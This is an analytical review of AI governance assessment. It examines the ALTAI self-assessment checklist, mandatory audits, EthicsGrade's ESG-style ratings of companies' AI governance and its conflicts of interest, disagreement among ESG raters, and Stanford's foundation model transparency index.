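Companies already hire outside auditors to check their accounts, and Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham wanted to extend the practice to AI. They cite a 2021 proposal by Ryan Carrier, who linked audits to elements of trust such as predictability, control, security and fairness. They did not discuss who would pay the auditors or how much of a system the auditors could inspect, because they considered such details beyond their scope.

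Somebody would also have to decide what counts as passing, because ALTAI sets no required levels. An auditor could confirm that a team had attacked its own system to look for weaknesses, but not that it had done so thoroughly enough. Audits would help more with missing information, because an auditor with a right to see the documents would not have to guess about the vendor's data and tests, as the analysts in the Norwegian trial did.

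Illinois has since made audits compulsory for large frontier developers, the small group of companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models. SB 315, which the state's governor signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law would not require an audit of an airline that only buys a seat allocator. The audits start in 2028, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work.

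The European Union relies less on outside assessors than Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham expected. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems in the listed areas, including CV sorting and exam scoring, check their own compliance. This self-assessment is stricter than ALTAI because providers must follow a set procedure and keep documents that authorities can inspect.

### ALTAI in the public sector

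Radclyffe and colleagues wanted the proto-regulator in each country to insist on ALTAI for AI projects led by public bodies. Their model was the UK government's move to the web. After a few early successes, such as online checks of car safety certificates, the government made its web projects go through a central digital team. They proposed giving the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body, legal powers to do the same for AI.

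Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham gave two British failures from 2020 as reasons. One was the algorithm that allocated exam results when pupils could not sit exams. ALTAI might have helped here, because its questions would have made the team consider which pupils the algorithm could treat unfairly. The other was the loss of Covid test results in the National Health Service's systems. The articles they cite call this an Excel error, so a checklist for AI would probably not have caught it.

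Making ALTAI compulsory could also inflate its scores, since a team that needs approval for a project has a reason to mark itself generously. Governments could reduce this problem by requiring public bodies to publish their answers and supporting evidence, and by giving the scores little weight.

The authors also wanted the UK to work with European bodies on a common, internationally recognised assessment scheme. Radclyffe was more sceptical when he spoke to Grady the same month. He said that a single set of global standards would fail, because facial recognition that seemed slick to him in China would get a very different reaction in Germany. A common scheme could use the same questions everywhere and let each country decide which answers to accept, but then a good rating in China would not reassure a German customer.

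### Does ALTAI "de-risk" a company?

Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham begin their case for early adoption with the technology industry's shared reputation. A few mistakes can destroy trust in every company, so they argue that protecting that trust is in everyone's interest. But a company benefits from its competitors' care even if it does nothing itself, so shared reputation is a better argument for regulation than for voluntary adoption.

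Their claim that ALTAI can substantially "de-risk" an organisation is more attractive to an individual company. It rests on the excuses they say a company could give after a failure. If it had scored low, it could say it was already fixing the problem, and if it had scored high, it could say it had taken every reasonable step. If both excuses work, the score should make no difference to how anyone reacts to the failure.

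Suppose two companies run delivery robots, and a robot from each injures a pedestrian. The first company had rated itself 1 for technical robustness and safety, and the second had rated itself 4. The first sent out robots it knew were unsafe. The second may have rated itself too generously, faced a hazard the checklist missed, or been unlucky. An investigator would need to see the second company's tests and maintenance records to find out which, and could largely ignore the company's score.

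The low-score excuse is reasonable only if the company had a plan, paid for the repairs and limited the robots' use in the meantime. Because ALTAI results are confidential, it would also have to prove that it completed the assessment before the accident. The authors themselves make the high-score excuse conditional on someone continuing to update ALTAI in response to feedback. The expert group has disbanded and its final list dates from 2020, so the condition appears unmet.

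ALTAI can still reduce risk. For example, a team may discover that it has no fall-back plan and write one. The plan makes an accident less likely or less serious, but a company that ignores ALTAI's recommendations gets no such protection. The authors acknowledge that independent audits would do more to build trust.

### How EthicsGrade rated companies

Radclyffe got the idea for EthicsGrade at Fidelity International, where investment teams began asking him about governance at companies they were investing in. The business rated what it called corporate digital responsibility, which covered cybersecurity, the social effects of algorithms and the environmental impact of computing.

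A-Team Insight's *EthicsGrade Measures the ESG Risks of ESG Technology* describes how EthicsGrade rated companies. EthicsGrade first scraped public information about a company. It then chose about 20 questions it considered most material to that company and invited the company to reply with non-public information before it calculated the scores. Visitors to EthicsGrade's website could read reports for free if they answered a short questionnaire, which included a question about whether they cared more about bees or dolphins. Their answers helped EthicsGrade judge what was material.

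The number of questions seems to have changed. TechRound's profile of the company, *15. EthicsGrade*, refers to the 60 most relevant questions out of 300, some with answers already filled in. Both versions adapt the questions to the company, which ALTAI does only to a limited extent.

In April 2023, EthicsGrade launched a platform that used GPT, OpenAI's language model, to extract information from company websites and long documents, according to the press release *EthicsGrade utilises ChatGPT to firm up ESG ratings* (Finextra, 2023). It began with about 300 companies and planned to cover all 3,600 in its database by the end of the year. Radclyffe acknowledged the irony of using AI to help rate companies' AI governance and said that people still played a significant part in the process.

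### What the scores measured

Tech Monitor reported EthicsGrade's results for more than 200 companies while the AI Act was still a draft. Microsoft was the only company to earn an A.

| Company or sector | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's cloud, hardware, Teams and Skype divisions | 80 each |
| Cloud providers, average | 65.5 |
| HR software providers, average | 50.1 |
| Revolut, a financial technology company | 39 |
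| Diem, a digital currency project backed by Meta | 35 |
| Meta4, a Spanish HR software provider | 23.7 |

Dating apps had the lowest average score of any sector. Radclyffe said this reflected their resistance to outside assessment of their AI policies. They may also have governed AI badly, but an investor could not tell from a low score how much was due to bad governance and how much to a lack of disclosure.

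The summaries in the 2023 press release show the problem more clearly. Apple scored 65.49, a C, and HSBC scored 56.52, a D. Both summaries state that the company "was not found to have" an AI ethics board. This wording does not make clear whether the company had no board or EthicsGrade found no evidence of one. TikTok scored 32.03, and one criticism was that it seemed to lack transparency about how AI ethics committees were funded.

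The scores reflected more than disclosure. Google's cloud business scored well partly because it analysed the ethical risks of its work as well as publishing principles. But EthicsGrade probably learned about those analyses from Google's publications, so a company that did similar work privately could have scored lower. Auditors could test how much this mattered by inspecting internal governance at a sample of rated companies and comparing their findings with the scores.

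Company size may also have affected the results. The summaries mention chief digital officers, ethics boards, and consultation with unions about automation, all of which are easier for a large corporation to provide. Radclyffe attributed the gap between financial technology companies and traditional banks to their investors, who want growth from financial technology companies and caution from banks. But banks also have more staff to create committees and write policies. If that raised their scores, EthicsGrade had the weakness that the review criticises in ALTAI, although EthicsGrade's questions varied by company.

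Radclyffe told A-Team Insight that asking only the most material questions produced a very good response rate. According to EthicsGrade's later profile, however, the company had struggled to obtain non-public data as it tried to extend its work to wider ESG issues. Both accounts could be true of different periods, but ratings of thousands of companies probably relied heavily on public information.

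### From ratings to questionnaires

This difficulty led EthicsGrade to start selling MagicAnswer, a tool that lets a company paste in an investor's ESG question and receive a predicted answer with evidence and a confidence rating. Tess Buckley, an analyst at EthicsGrade, told The Fintech Times' *Demystifying ESG Reporting* that the company measured its impact by how many highly accurate predictions it provided. That is a reasonable way to test whether the tool saves time, but it doesn't measure whether anyone governs AI better.

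A-Team Insight reported that a similar product, EthicsAnswer, also grew out of EthicsGrade. TechRound's *41. EthicsAnswer* names Radclyffe, who had started by grading companies for investors, as the product's founder. It says EthicsAnswer completes questionnaires for companies, including those from customers and from rating agencies such as EcoVadis.

### Ratings that reflect a client's values

EthicsGrade also promised ratings that reflected what each client cared about. Radclyffe joked to Grady that EthicsGrade would have succeeded when the *New York Times* and the *New York Post* were both clients and the same engine gave each an ESG index for its own audience. The simplest way to tailor ratings is to give each topic a weight, but changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two firms.

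| Firm (invented figures) | Data protection | Environment | Equal weights | 70% data protection, 30% environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 68 |
| B | 50 | 75 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Firm B scores higher with equal weights, but Firm A moves ahead once data protection counts for more than about 54% of the total. Two clients can therefore rank the same firms differently without either making a mistake. This is fine for an investor choosing shares, but it undermines the review's claim that a company can learn from peer comparison how urgently to act, because Firm A would be behind its competitor under one client's weights and well ahead under the other's.

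A rating agency can instead set the weights itself. EcoVadis (2026) scores companies on four themes and gives each theme a weight from 1 to 4, depending on the company's industry, size and risk profile. This is close to what Radclyffe and his co-authors wanted from ALTAI, but it makes comparison harder because companies with the same theme scores can get different overall ratings. Suppose there were only two themes, and two companies each scored 80 on the first and 40 on the second. A company with weights of 4 and 1 would get 72 overall, while one with weights of 1 and 4 would get 48.

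### EthicsGrade's connection to the review

Institut Louis Bachelier's *Ethics Grade* describes a platform that EthicsGrade was building to identify each organisation's risks and compare its governance with that of its peers. The platform is very close to the review's main recommendation. Wider demand for such ratings would have benefited EthicsGrade.

The text of the review never names EthicsGrade. It cites *Ethical by Design* (2020), a preprint by Radclyffe and Nodell on measuring and managing digital ethics in companies, to support the view that ethical AI requires ways of hearing from the people it affects. Radclyffe gave similar advice in *AI Is an ESG Issue* (BRINK News). He thought a single code of conduct was of little help, and wanted companies to find out what each group cares about and explain how they resolve conflicts. He suggested that engineers could learn from five or ten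 worked decisions, much as lawyers use case law.

Radclyffe's business interest may have influenced the recommendations, but he may equally have founded EthicsGrade because he already believed in ratings. The company's absence from the argument does not show that he concealed his interest, because authors declare such interests separately. The *Policies and publication ethics* of the journal's publisher, Frontiers, makes the corresponding author responsible for the declaration. Readers should still know about the connection, because the review recommends the kind of product he sold and barely discusses its drawbacks.

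### How much ESG raters disagree

The main drawback is that ESG raters often disagree. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six prominent agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean that they moved together perfectly. The researchers then divided the disagreement into three sources:

- measurement, where agencies assess the same topic with different indicators: 56%
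- scope, where they include different topics: 38%
- weights, where they give topics different importance: 6%

These results challenge Radclyffe's answer to inconsistent ratings, which was to tailor them to each client's values. Differences in values can explain why investors choose different topics or weights, but not why two agencies reach different conclusions about the same company's data protection. Such differences in measurement were the largest source of disagreement. The researchers also found that an agency's overall view of a company influenced its scores on particular topics. AI governance may be no easier to measure, given how widely the assessors in the Norwegian trial disagreed.

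The EU has responded with Regulation 2024/3005, which has applied since July 2026. It puts ESG rating providers under the supervision of the European Securities and Markets Authority and requires them to publish their methods. Providers can keep different methods, so their ratings will still disagree, but investors can better understand why. In its published methodology, the financial data company LSEG (2026) now names the legal entity responsible for its ratings in the EU.

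The regulation also stops rating providers from selling consultancy to investors or companies. Software that fills in questionnaires might not count as consultancy, but a business that sold such software to the companies it graded would have a similar conflict of interest.

Even if ESG raters agreed perfectly, companies could still harm society without hurting their shareholders, as they often do according to *Making ESG Real* (2022), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Radclyffe described AI governance to BRINK News as a matter of investors' exposure to risks and liabilities. But the review's own example of unethical technology is a legal, profitable social network that damages its users' mental health. A rating of risks to investors could miss that harm entirely, so it would be a poor guide for the citizens whom Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham also wanted to inform.

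### Stanford's transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce, has the narrower scope of measuring how much developers of large AI models disclose. Developers get one point for each of 100 published indicators they meet. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had changed the indicators and added companies.

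The index provides the peer comparison that Radclyffe and colleagues wanted, and anyone can see which missing disclosures lowered a company's score. It does not treat openness as proof of good governance. A developer can raise its score by publishing more about its training data without changing the model.
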